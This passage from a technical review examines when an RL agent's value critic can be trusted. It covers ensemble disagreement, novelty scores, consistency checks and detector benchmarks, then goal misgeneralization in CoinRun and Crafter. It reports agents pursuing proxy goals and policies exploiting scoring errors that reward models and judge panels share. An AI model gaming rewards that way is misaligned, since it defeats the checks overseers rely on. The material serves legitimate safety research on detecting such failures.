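D(s) = √[(1/N) Σ (Vᵢ(s) − V̄(s))²],

where N is the number of critics and V̄ is their average. With two critics this is half the gap between them, the measure that Zhang and colleagues use.

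Suppose five critics are trained only in the five cells nearest the coin. Five steps from the coin, they return 6.5, 6.6, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.5, so D, the standard deviation of their estimates, is 0.08. At twenty steps they return −4.4, 0.3, 3.1, 5.6 and 8.2, and D is 4.4. The training data constrain the estimates at five steps, but at twenty steps each network extrapolates differently, and their average is 2.56 when the true value is 1.35. To set an alarm threshold, the tester computes D on held-out states from the training environment and flags any reading above, say, the 99th percentile. About one normal reading in a hundred will then raise a false alarm.

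Disagreement among critics reflects a lack of data, which is different from randomness in the returns. At the trapdoor cell, where a third of runs earn nothing, well-trained critics all correctly return about 5.6, although any single run ends far from that value. Some critics predict the whole distribution of returns, and the spread of that distribution isn't a warning sign either. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a fair coin. After many flips, the uncertainty about the chance of heads nearly vanishes, but the predicted outcomes stay split between heads and tails. When data are few, random returns can also make critics differ, so *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) cautions that variance among critics alone can't distinguish noise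 from a shift.

Critics can also disagree about the value of a state but agree about which action is best there. If one critic returns 4 for left and 6 for right, and another returns 7 and 9, their estimates for each action differ by 3, but both rate right 2 higher than left. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats each critic's values for all the actions in a state as one vector, and the ensemble as a set of plausible vectors. This approach generalises SAC-N, an offline method that uses the smallest estimate among N critics. Someone choosing between actions should measure how much the critics disagree about the difference between the actions' values.

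### Critics that share a target

Critics in an ensemble can agree because of how they were trained, even when their shared value is unreliable. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and five critics estimate the value of an action missing from the data at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The action follows a recorded step with no reward. If each critic uses its own estimate in its target, the targets for the recorded step are 4.5, 5.4, 6.3, 7.2 and 8.1, so the disagreement carries back to that step, reduced only by the discount. Many algorithms instead compute one cautious target for all the critics, such as one based on the mean minus one standard deviation, which here gives 0.9 × (7 − 1.41) = 5.03. All five critics then learn 5.03 and their disagreement at that step is 0, although the value still rests on a guess about an unseen action. TD3 has the same problem because both of its critics train towards the smaller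 of their two estimates, so the gap between them shows little about uncertainty at later steps.

In *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum show a further problem with shared targets. Subtracting the critics' disagreement at every target, which should lower the estimates, can raise them. Their proof covers very wide networks, for which each estimate is a weighted sum of the training targets, and some weights can be negative. Suppose the disagreement is 1 at action X and 4 at action Y, and X's estimate puts a weight of −0.5 on a target that depends on Y. The subtraction lowers Y's estimate by 4, which lowers that target by 3.6 after discounting and raises X's estimate by 1.8. Subtracting X's own disagreement of 1 still leaves X's estimate 0.8 higher than it would be with no correction. With separate targets, the correction is a standard deviation computed at the end, so it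 can never raise an estimate. The paper also reports 1,000 small simulations with linear critics, excluding those in which learning would diverge. In 221 of the rest, the shared-target correction raised at least one estimate.

In experiments on offline learning, separate targets mattered most on hard tasks. On mazes where a four-legged robot has to join parts of recorded routes, both kinds of shared target failed completely, with 4 critics and with 64. On one large maze, separate targets scored 72.6 with 64 critics and 46.8 with 4. Ensembles that save computation by sharing most of one network were very unreliable on the mazes. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes a similar shortcut for process reward models, which measures disagreement among several output heads on one shared network. The maze results are a reason for caution about that shortcut.

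These results measure how well the policies performed, so they don't show how closely disagreement tracked the critics' errors. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles needed an extra penalty on unrecorded actions when the data came only from experts. They suggest that, without examples of worse actions, the critics have no basis for predicting a sensible range of values.

### Randomised priors

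Separate targets don't guarantee disagreement where data are missing. If no recorded run earned a reward, every target is 0, and five ordinary networks may all learn to return 0 everywhere, including in cells that no run reached. Osband and colleagues prevent this by adding to each critic a second network with random weights that training never changes:

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + pₖ(s, a).

Training adjusts only fₖ, so that fₖ + pₖ fits the data. If the fixed network pₖ returns 3 in a recorded cell whose target is 0, fₖ learns to return −3 there. Away from the data, fₖ isn't trained to cancel pₖ, so the members' sums tend to differ. Each member also trains on its own random half of the data and its own targets. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of values that remains plausible given the prior and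 the data.

Ensembles with fixed random networks were tested on a chain of decisions in which the agent must move right N times to earn a reward, with a small penalty for each move right. Random exploration takes on the order of 2ᴺ episodes. With 20 members and fixed random networks, learning time grew roughly as N³ up to the largest problem, N = 60, while ensembles without those networks didn't scale. So the critics kept disagreeing about unvisited states long enough to lead the agent there. The experiment doesn't show that the size of the disagreement matches the size of the error. Disagreement depends on how large the designer makes the fixed outputs, so a tester has to set the alarm threshold on states with measured returns. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that priors of this general kind, defined over a network's outputs, gave better-calibrated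 uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

A novelty score ignores the value estimate and measures how unusual the input is. The Mahalanobis distance compares a feature vector x with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training data:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ),

where λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. In the five-cell corridor, with distance to the coin as the only feature, μ is 3 and the variance is 2. The score is 2 at five steps and 144.5 at twenty.

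Because it uses the covariance, the score can also detect new combinations of familiar features. In the corridor with the gate, suppose the first feature is 1 if the gate is open and the second is 1 if the agent holds a key, and each is 0 otherwise. The training data contained only (1, 0) and (0, 1). With λ = 0.01, both score about 1, while a shut gate without a key, (0, 0), scores 50. An alternative is to estimate the density of the training data around x and flag low densities. This does not assume that the data form a single elliptical cloud, but it works poorly when there are many features.

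A tester can compute either score on the raw input or on the activations of one of the critic's hidden layers. A score on the raw input may flag new wallpaper in the corridor even if the critic ignores wallpaper, while a score on a hidden layer may fail to flag a missing coin if the critic never learned to represent the coin. A score based on states alone also misses an unseen action in a familiar state.

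*RE-SAC* (2026) trained agents to control a fleet of buses and grouped states by Mahalanobis distance. The gap between the critic's estimates and the measured returns rose sharply with distance for two standard algorithms. But the paper also notes that rareness isn't the same as uncertainty. Osband and colleagues give a simple example in which reward is a linear function of the features. A rare input can then lie in a direction that is already well measured in the data, so its value is nearly certain. Errors can also be large in common states, for example when taking a maximum causes overestimation.

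### Consistency checks

Two readings can contradict each other even when nobody knows the right answer to either. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program much stronger than any human. It scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They used four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling leaves the evaluation unchanged.
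- Swapping the two sides' positions leaves it unchanged for the player to move.
- When only one move is legal, playing it doesn't change the evaluation.
- Playing the program's own recommended move should hardly change it.

For the first rule they generated 200,000 positions and took the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. The others used 400,000 positions from recorded games. The program examined 400 positions in its search for each evaluation. The table gives the share of cases in which the two evaluations differed by more than each amount:

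| Check | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move, because the move was a blunder. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

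For an agent that collects rewards along the way, the last rule means comparing V(s) with r + γV(s′), the reward received plus the discounted reading one step later. In a random environment, the tester has to average r + γV(s′) over many visits to s. The gap can be small even when the error is large. If every estimate is too high by c, the two sides differ by only (1 − γ)c, which is 0.5 for an error of 50 at a discount of 0.99. Comparing readings n steps apart raises the gap to (1 − γⁿ)c, or about 32 after 100 steps.

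TD learning minimises the one-step gap directly, so a TD critic can pass this check in its training states and still be wrong, like the one with leaked values in the empty corridor. The symmetry check assumes that the policy plays equally well in both versions. If an agent has only walked right, its true value in a mirrored corridor may be lower.

Passing one check is only weak evidence that a reading would pass the others. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts of future events. When they prompted it to consider each question together with its negation, large contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

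### Errors that every critic shares

If the coin is removed from the corridor, the five critics still output 6.5, 6.6, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.5 at five cells from the right end, where the floor and walls look as they did in training. The true value there is now 0. The coin always stood at the right end during training, so distance to the end predicted the return as well as distance to the coin did, and all five critics learned to use the end wall.

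The average squared error of an ensemble has two parts:

(1/N) Σ (Vᵢ − V)² = (V̄ − V)² + D²,

where V is the true value. The first part is the error of the average, and the second is the disagreement. At twenty steps from the coin, the total is 20.4, of which disagreement makes up 19.0. In the corridor without a coin, the total is 43.0 and disagreement makes up 0.006. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of models that judge answers: disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges share, and a search for high-scoring answers can exploit that error. More critics shrink the independent errors, or noise, in the average and leave the shared error as it was.

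The other signals can fail here too. Giving each critic a fixed random network probably doesn't help, because the input is so close to the training data that each critic still cancels out its own random network. The one-step check fails only in the last cell, where the critics output 10 but no reward arrives.

Ensembles work against errors that differ between members. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) trained new agents on learned reward functions. With a single reward network, almost as many new agents did substantially worse than the original agents as did better. With the average of five networks, all of them did at least as well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models made trained language models exploit scoring errors less, but some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake. Ensembles whose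 members started from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in their final training.

Even models from different developers share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected by chance, and the more accurate models were more alike. For a panel of ten judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation ρ of 0.206 between their errors. The number of independent votes to which this is equivalent,

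n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

is 3.5. At that correlation no number of judges is worth more than 1/ρ, or about five, independent ones. If one judge was wrong, another was wrong half the time.

One response is to train models to differ wherever the data allow it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in the game *CoinRun* by giving their algorithm unlabelled images from levels where the coin had moved. It produced two reward functions that fitted the training levels equally well, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level. Their disagreement reveals an ambiguity that an ordinary ensemble would miss. The test covers rewards in a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how well it works elsewhere.

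### Detection rates and false alarms

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs of each of nine kinds of disturbance, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or delayed observations. The table gives averages over the nine disturbances for five of the detectors. AUROC is the chance that a disturbed step scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal steps flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of disturbed steps. The delay is the number of steps before the first alarm at each detector's ordinary threshold. Runs with no alarm are assigned a delay of 334.

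| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Density | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among next-state predictors | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

An average false-alarm rate of 38% is too high for most uses. If 5% of readings come from disturbed steps, only about one alarm in nine is correct. The rate also varies widely with the type of disturbance. The best detector for noisy sensors had no false alarms, while the lowest rate for delayed observations was 85%, probably because each delayed observation looks normal by itself. The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score seen on normal validation data.

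The benchmark covers one agent in one environment and tests only whether a change in the situation is detected. This is only partial evidence about whether a critic's estimate is wrong, since a critic can stay accurate after a change and can also make errors when nothing has changed. The benchmark also measures disagreement among models that predict the next state. An equivalent benchmark for disagreement among critics would have to compare the alarms with measured returns.

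For reasoning scorers, the simplest warning sign is a score near 0.5. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker language models. The standard corrections it tested worked poorly on competition problems that differed from the ones used to fit them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports better results with a judge that answers whether each step is correct. The judge's AUROC on ProcessBench was 0.972, against 0.954 for a dedicated process reward model, and 100 labels cut its calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. The correction carried over to other subjects but not to code, where 100 new labels reduced the error only from 0.142 to 0.090.

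Disagreement between different kinds of verifier can be a reason to abstain. *Theoria* (2026) checks each rewriting step of a solution and compares this method with two language models that judge the solution as a whole. When only solutions that passed both kinds of check were accepted, 95–96% of them were right, 4 to 5 percentage points more than with any method alone, but only 42–47% of cases were accepted. At least one of the three methods was right on 13 of the 15 problems where any of them made an error, which is encouraging but rests on few problems. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measures confidence by the share of independently trained models that give the same answer, which also depends on the models making different errors.

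### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, along with those that can prove an error:

1. Compare the reading with the largest and smallest possible returns, and discard it if it falls outside them.
2. Test symmetries and compare the reading with later ones. A clear contradiction proves that at least one of the readings is wrong but not which, so discard both unless measured returns settle it.
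3. Compute a novelty score on the raw input and on the critic's hidden layer, including the action when reading a Q-value. A high score means that the data don't support the reading, even if it happens to be right.
4. Measure disagreement among critics that trained separately with their own targets. If the only critics available shared a target, ignore their agreement but take any large disagreement seriously.
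5. List the features that always accompanied reward in training, and check whether any of them has separated from it in the present situation. If one has, edit that cue and see whether the reading follows it. Critics that share a proxy can pass the first four checks, so this step matters most when they all pass.
6. If the decision is important and it is safe to run the policy, run it from that state and compare the returns. No combination of the earlier checks replaces this.

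Each additional check adds false alarms. Four checks that each flag 1% of normal readings can together flag up to 4%, so the thresholds should reflect the harm of discarding a good reading as well as the harm of trusting a bad one.

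## Reading values where an agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting earns little reward, so an accurate value estimate would be low there and could serve as a warning. But the critic learned from the same experience as the policy. If the policy learned to pursue a feature because it always accompanied the reward in training, the critic may have learned to value that feature too, and its estimate would stay high while the agent earned little. Direct evidence on this comes mainly from one set of experiments with the game CoinRun.

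### Skilled behaviour towards the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or behaves erratically.

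Their formal version compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some unknown reward function R and averages over the possibilities,

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of R. The other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without any goal, and averages over such rules to get p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. They computed both in a 20-by-20 grid. For a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, −log p was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the goal explanation fits far better. For a policy that wandered when it started from an unfamiliar cell, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device.

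Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward. In games, researchers therefore mostly judge an agent's goal by watching where it goes.

### Moving the coin

In the CoinRun experiment, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, next to a wall. Collecting it gave the only reward, 10, and ended the episode. The agent trained with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

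An agent that ignores coins still collects some by chance, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that always moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5%. They suggest that the difference may come from the agent avoiding monsters and holes rather than from any attraction to the coin.

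When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why a small share of such levels can matter and why a still smaller share might not. The paper calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does substantially worse on the true goal than the best policy does. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls short of the best policy by at most 1 in each of those levels and by nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can therefore stop at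 the proxy policy when α is no larger than ε.

Like the rare states discussed earlier, very rare levels barely affect a critic's training error. But if the distinguishing levels make up 2% of the training data, overestimating values by 6.56 in them adds 0.86 to the mean squared error, which training should tend to reduce.

In three grid games by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% figure isn't a general threshold.

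### Two tests of the critic

Langosco and colleagues then examined the critic in CoinRun directly by comparing its average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. A visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

A high value at the end is expected when the coin is there, because the estimate mostly reflects the chance of finishing, as with the CoinRun critic discussed earlier, and an agent near the end has few obstacles left to survive. But the estimate was just as high there without a coin, which is suspicious. Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the return from those states, but Armstrong and colleagues show their own agent jumping against the end wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, which earns 0 from then on. Saliency maps of the critic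 highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though what an estimate depends on can't be established from such maps alone.

In the other test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at about step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and fell once the agent had gone through. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall in all 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%, at least for this agent. If the actor had pursued whatever the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, although the two shared most of one network.

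The difference fits the earlier point that a critic needs to know how far away the reward is, while an actor often doesn't. During training, the wall reliably marked the last few steps. The critic also influenced the actor only during training, through its estimates for the states visited then, and none of those states lay beyond the wall.

These tests cover one game and one training method. An agent trained by Q-learning, which selects actions using its value estimates, might have stopped at the wall. The fall in value beyond the wall is also hard to interpret, because the critic had not been trained on such scenes and might have output a lower value for that reason alone.

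### Why the training data can't settle the question

Suppose two reward functions, R and R′, give the same reward for every step that the agent takes in training. From any state s in the training data, the value under R is

V(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + …], with s₀ = s.

If the policy's later steps also lie within the training data, every term is the same under R′, so the two values are equal. This has to hold for all the policies that gathered data, including the poorly trained early ones. It does in CoinRun, because even a random policy can only find the coin at the end of the level.

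A reward function affects training only through the rewards it produces. If R and R′ produce identical rewards during training, they also produce identical returns, targets and weight updates. Training on either one from the same initial weights and random numbers yields exactly the same critic and actor. So nothing in the training record determines whether the critic predicts coins or arrivals at the end.

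The two reward functions can still assign different values to a new state. Suppose R gives a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and R′ gives 10 for reaching the last cell of the corridor. In training the coin is always in the last cell, so both give values of 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56. If the agent instead starts five steps from the right end with the coin two steps to its left, the actor still walks right, as it learned to do, and reaches the end without the coin. The state's value is therefore 0 under R and 6.56 under R′, so any estimate from the critic is wrong by at least 3.28, half the gap, under one of them.

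Moving the coin doesn't always separate the two in this way. If the coin is two steps ahead of the agent and the end of the corridor is five steps ahead, the agent walks into the coin by accident. The true value is 9, but a critic that bases its estimate on the distance to the end returns 6.56, which is too low.

Langosco and colleagues relate this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. They cite Amin and Singh, who distinguish two reasons why it can fail. Some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, leave the ranking of policies unchanged in every environment. Other reward functions call for different behaviour in some situations, but those situations are never observed. Goal misgeneralization can arise for the second reason, and the remedy is to include situations where the reward functions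 differ.

More data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. Hilton and colleagues' network relied less on backgrounds when it was trained on more levels, because the backgrounds varied. In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin's position never varied, so even 100,000 levels didn't resolve the ambiguity. Training more critics doesn't resolve it either, since they can all learn to rely on the same cue.

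The agent's behaviour in a new state then depends on the network, its starting weights and the order of training. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze where colour and shape both identified the goal. Some agents' preference between the two changed when only the random seed changed.

The outcome is partly predictable, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find particular objects in mazes, then tested each on 276 pairings of objects. For each of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they fitted a score for every object to the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairings. In 89.7% of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach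 more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. These results concern the agents' behaviour, and their critics may rely on other features, as in CoinRun.

### The case that the estimate fails when it is needed

One interpretation of the CoinRun result is that a critic is useless for detecting goal misgeneralization. The critic's estimate should have fallen when the agent ran past the coin, because the agent was then unlikely to get a reward. Instead it stayed high and peaked near the wall, where there was nothing left to collect. The estimate was also within the normal range for a level that was going well, so comparing it with the largest possible return would not have revealed the error.

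Testing on more levels like those in training, as someone would naturally do before deployment, wouldn't detect this error either. By the identifiability argument, a critic can match the measured return in every training level and every held-out level with the coin at the end, and still fail once the coin is placed elsewhere.

Other signals from inside the agent do little better in the same game. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask a better-trained agent for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

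Trinh and colleagues then trained separate controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A controller that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. One that received only the original agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't. The researchers suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If a critic's features also lacked it, no reading from that critic could show that the coin had moved.

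That explanation may not hold for every CoinRun agent. Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their network that responded to coins and raised the value estimate. Trinh and colleagues studied a different network with different methods, and they looked at the features of its policy. A critic could also detect coins but give them little weight, because the wall already predicted the reward.

### The case that the error reveals the proxy

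On the other view, a wrong value estimate can still be informative because it is consistently wrong. When the estimate rises towards the end wall whether or not a coin is there, it is roughly what a correct critic would return if the agent were rewarded for reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues found the critic's proxy by looking for this pattern.

The corridor shows how it would work. Put the coin two steps to the agent's left, as before, and vary the agent's distance from the right end. The actor walks right and earns nothing from any of these positions. The table gives the estimates of three possible critics:

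| Steps to the right end | Critic that follows the end | Critic that follows the coin | Critic that returns the training average | Measured return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 9 | 8.19 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.56 | 9 | 8.19 | 0 |

All three critics are useless for forecasting the agent's reward. They are hard to tell apart from a single estimate, but their estimates change differently with position. The critic that follows the coin has learned which goal is rewarded, but it forecasts this agent's reward worst of the three because its estimates are based on an actor that would turn back for the coin.

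The best recent evidence that critics encode this kind of structure comes from Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where it earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 as its health changes. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond, and made edited versions of each with the diamond, the pickaxe or both removed. The critic gave the original state the highest value in 95.6% of cases, so it wasn't simply responding to the sight of a diamond.

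Naderi and colleagues also found that the critic relied too heavily on the agent's inventory. The agent can't see a list of its completed achievements, but it can see its inventory, which fills up as it completes them. The researchers gave early states the inventory of late ones, and the reverse. For 89.1% of 10,000 pairs of states, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both the early and the late state. This drop is probably an error, because the rewards depend on achievements and changing the inventory doesn't complete any. An agent with an unexpectedly full inventory should have about as much reward left to collect, or find it easier to collect.

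In the same study, the agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, whereas slowly losing health does. The critic's estimate was negative in 71.8% of the states just before this happened. Someone who noticed the negative estimates could have suspected that the agent would do better by ending the episode. The behaviour stopped after the experimenters added a penalty of 2 for dying.

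These findings show that a critic's response to edits can reveal what it has learned, but they come from one agent, and many of the test states came from successful runs. The agent in Crafter was also not pursuing a proxy in a changed environment, since the lava was a sensible choice under the reward it received.

Inferring the agent's goal from its critic is harder than inferring the critic's cue, and the permeable wall is the clearest example. The critic's values peaked at the wall, implying that the agent would stay there, but the agent went through every time. Even when the critic is accurate, a peak may not mark a goal, because states on the way to a reward also have high values. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an Atari agent trained on a learned reward function in Montezuma's Revenge. The learned function gave reward in states that only led toward the real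 reward, such as the top of a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely and never fetched the key.

An edit also tests only the features that someone thought to change. Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin because they knew that the coin and the wall always appeared together.

The CoinRun critic failed to forecast reward. Its errors were a fairly good guide to the proxy it had learned, but they gave a wrong prediction about the actor. Whether critics usually fail this way is an open question. The CoinRun estimates might have gone wrong under any change of similar size, which would make the wall a minor detail, or only because this change separated the proxy from the reward.

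### A comparison that would decide

To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter needs shifts that separate the proxy from the reward and shifts that don't, and has to measure the critic's error in both. In CoinRun, four sets of levels would do:

| Levels | Position of the coin | Return for taking the coin | Return for reaching the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training levels | At the end | High | High |
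| New appearance | At the end | High | High |
| More enemies | At the end | Lower | Lower |
| Moved coin | Random | Lower | High |

The test then compares each critic's estimate with two returns measured on the same runs, one with a reward of 10 for taking the coin and one with a reward of 10 for reaching the end. Taking the coin normally ends an episode, so the test must let the run continue afterwards. Otherwise, the return for reaching the end will be missing whenever the agent hits the coin by accident. If training normalised the rewards, as it did for Langosco and colleagues, the critic's outputs must also be converted to the scale of the measured returns.

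The levels with more enemies control for the drop in return caused by moving the coin. Because of that drop, even a critic that always predicted the training average would have a large error when the coin is moved and a small one when it isn't. If the agent collects moved coins in 59% of levels, the experimenter should add enemies until it also finishes about 59% of the harder levels. A critic that always predicts the average would then have about the same error in both.

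The change in appearance also needs to be about as large as the change from moving the coin. A coin takes up very few pixels, so repainting the whole background would change the image much more. It would be fairer to move an object of similar size that has no effect on the reward. Novelty scores on the raw images can be used to check that the two changes are about equally unusual.

If the critic has learned the proxy, its estimates should match the end return in all four sets and differ greatly from the coin return only where the coin has moved. If it fails on any unfamiliar input, its estimates should also be wrong against both returns in the levels with a new appearance, by about as much as where the coin has moved. If its error against the coin return is small everywhere, the critic has learned the rewarded goal and can predict that this actor will miss it, so its estimates would work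 as a warning.

Since returns in CoinRun are close to either 0 or 10, their standard deviation is at most about 5, so 400 runs from a state give a standard error of at most about 0.25, which is ample for detecting errors of several points. The harder requirement is training many separate agents. A different seed can produce a different proxy, so even ten thousand images from one agent would reveal little about critics in general. The experimenter should also record where each actor goes, to find out how often an actor and its critic learn the same proxy, and repeat the test with a Q-learning agent.

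A limited search found no study that has run this comparison, though several have done parts of it. Langosco and colleagues varied the coin but didn't compare the critic's estimates with returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built levels of both kinds, at shares from 0.001% to 10% of the training mix, and reported only returns. Naderi and colleagues edited one cue at a time but didn't study a misgeneralized goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' levels would be a convenient starting point, since measuring the critic's error on them needs no new environment.

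### Keeping more than one reward hypothesis

If it's unclear from training which of two reward functions is right, one option is to learn both. Armstrong and colleagues obtained the two reward functions described earlier, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end of the level, after their agent had explored just 50 levels with moved coins. A person then looked at one example image for each function and chose the one whose image showed the intended goal. The agent trained on that function for another 100,000 steps.

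In the test, the agent trained on the reward function a human chose collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent and 65.4% for a version that trained on the average of the two reward functions instead. The result fits the identifiability argument well, because the new images included situations where the two functions differ, and choosing between them takes only one bit of information. However, the company that developed the algorithm also ran the test.

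The same idea could apply to critics, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't try it. Separate critics trained on each reward function would return the same value in training levels and different values where the coin had moved. In the corridor with the coin behind the agent, they would return 0 and 6.56 for the actor that walks right. A tester couldn't tell from the gap which estimate was correct, but would know to find out what the reward was for before relying on either.

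Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, replaced the human choice with a language model. Their agent learned to find cheese placed within an upper-right region of a maze, and the size of that region varied between experiments. After two thirds of the training, they showed GPT-4 a sample of the agent's runs and asked how the setup might fail. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 answered that the cheese and its location couldn't be told apart. They then ran the agent in mazes with cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward.

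This improved performance on random cheese positions in seven of the ten settings and made no difference in the other three. One of these was the setting where the cheese was always in the corner. In that setting, the reward model had learned from runs in other mazes, but the agent resumed training in mazes where going to the corner always meant going to the cheese. A better reward function can't correct an agent, or presumably its critic, if training never reaches a state where the two rewards differ.

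Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore change the levels instead of the reward. They train with an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's return falls furthest below the best possible. When an agent ignores the cheese, those are levels with the cheese away from the corner, so the agent trains on more of them. In one maze game, this prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest version, which could compute the best possible return exactly, worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried.

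When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary succeeded only if it could create them by editing other levels. It also needs a reliable reward in those levels. A poor estimate of the best possible return can mislead it, which is why one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. A critic trained on the adversary's levels would get many examples where the proxy and the reward differ. This should correct its estimates along with the policy, but nobody has reported measuring that.
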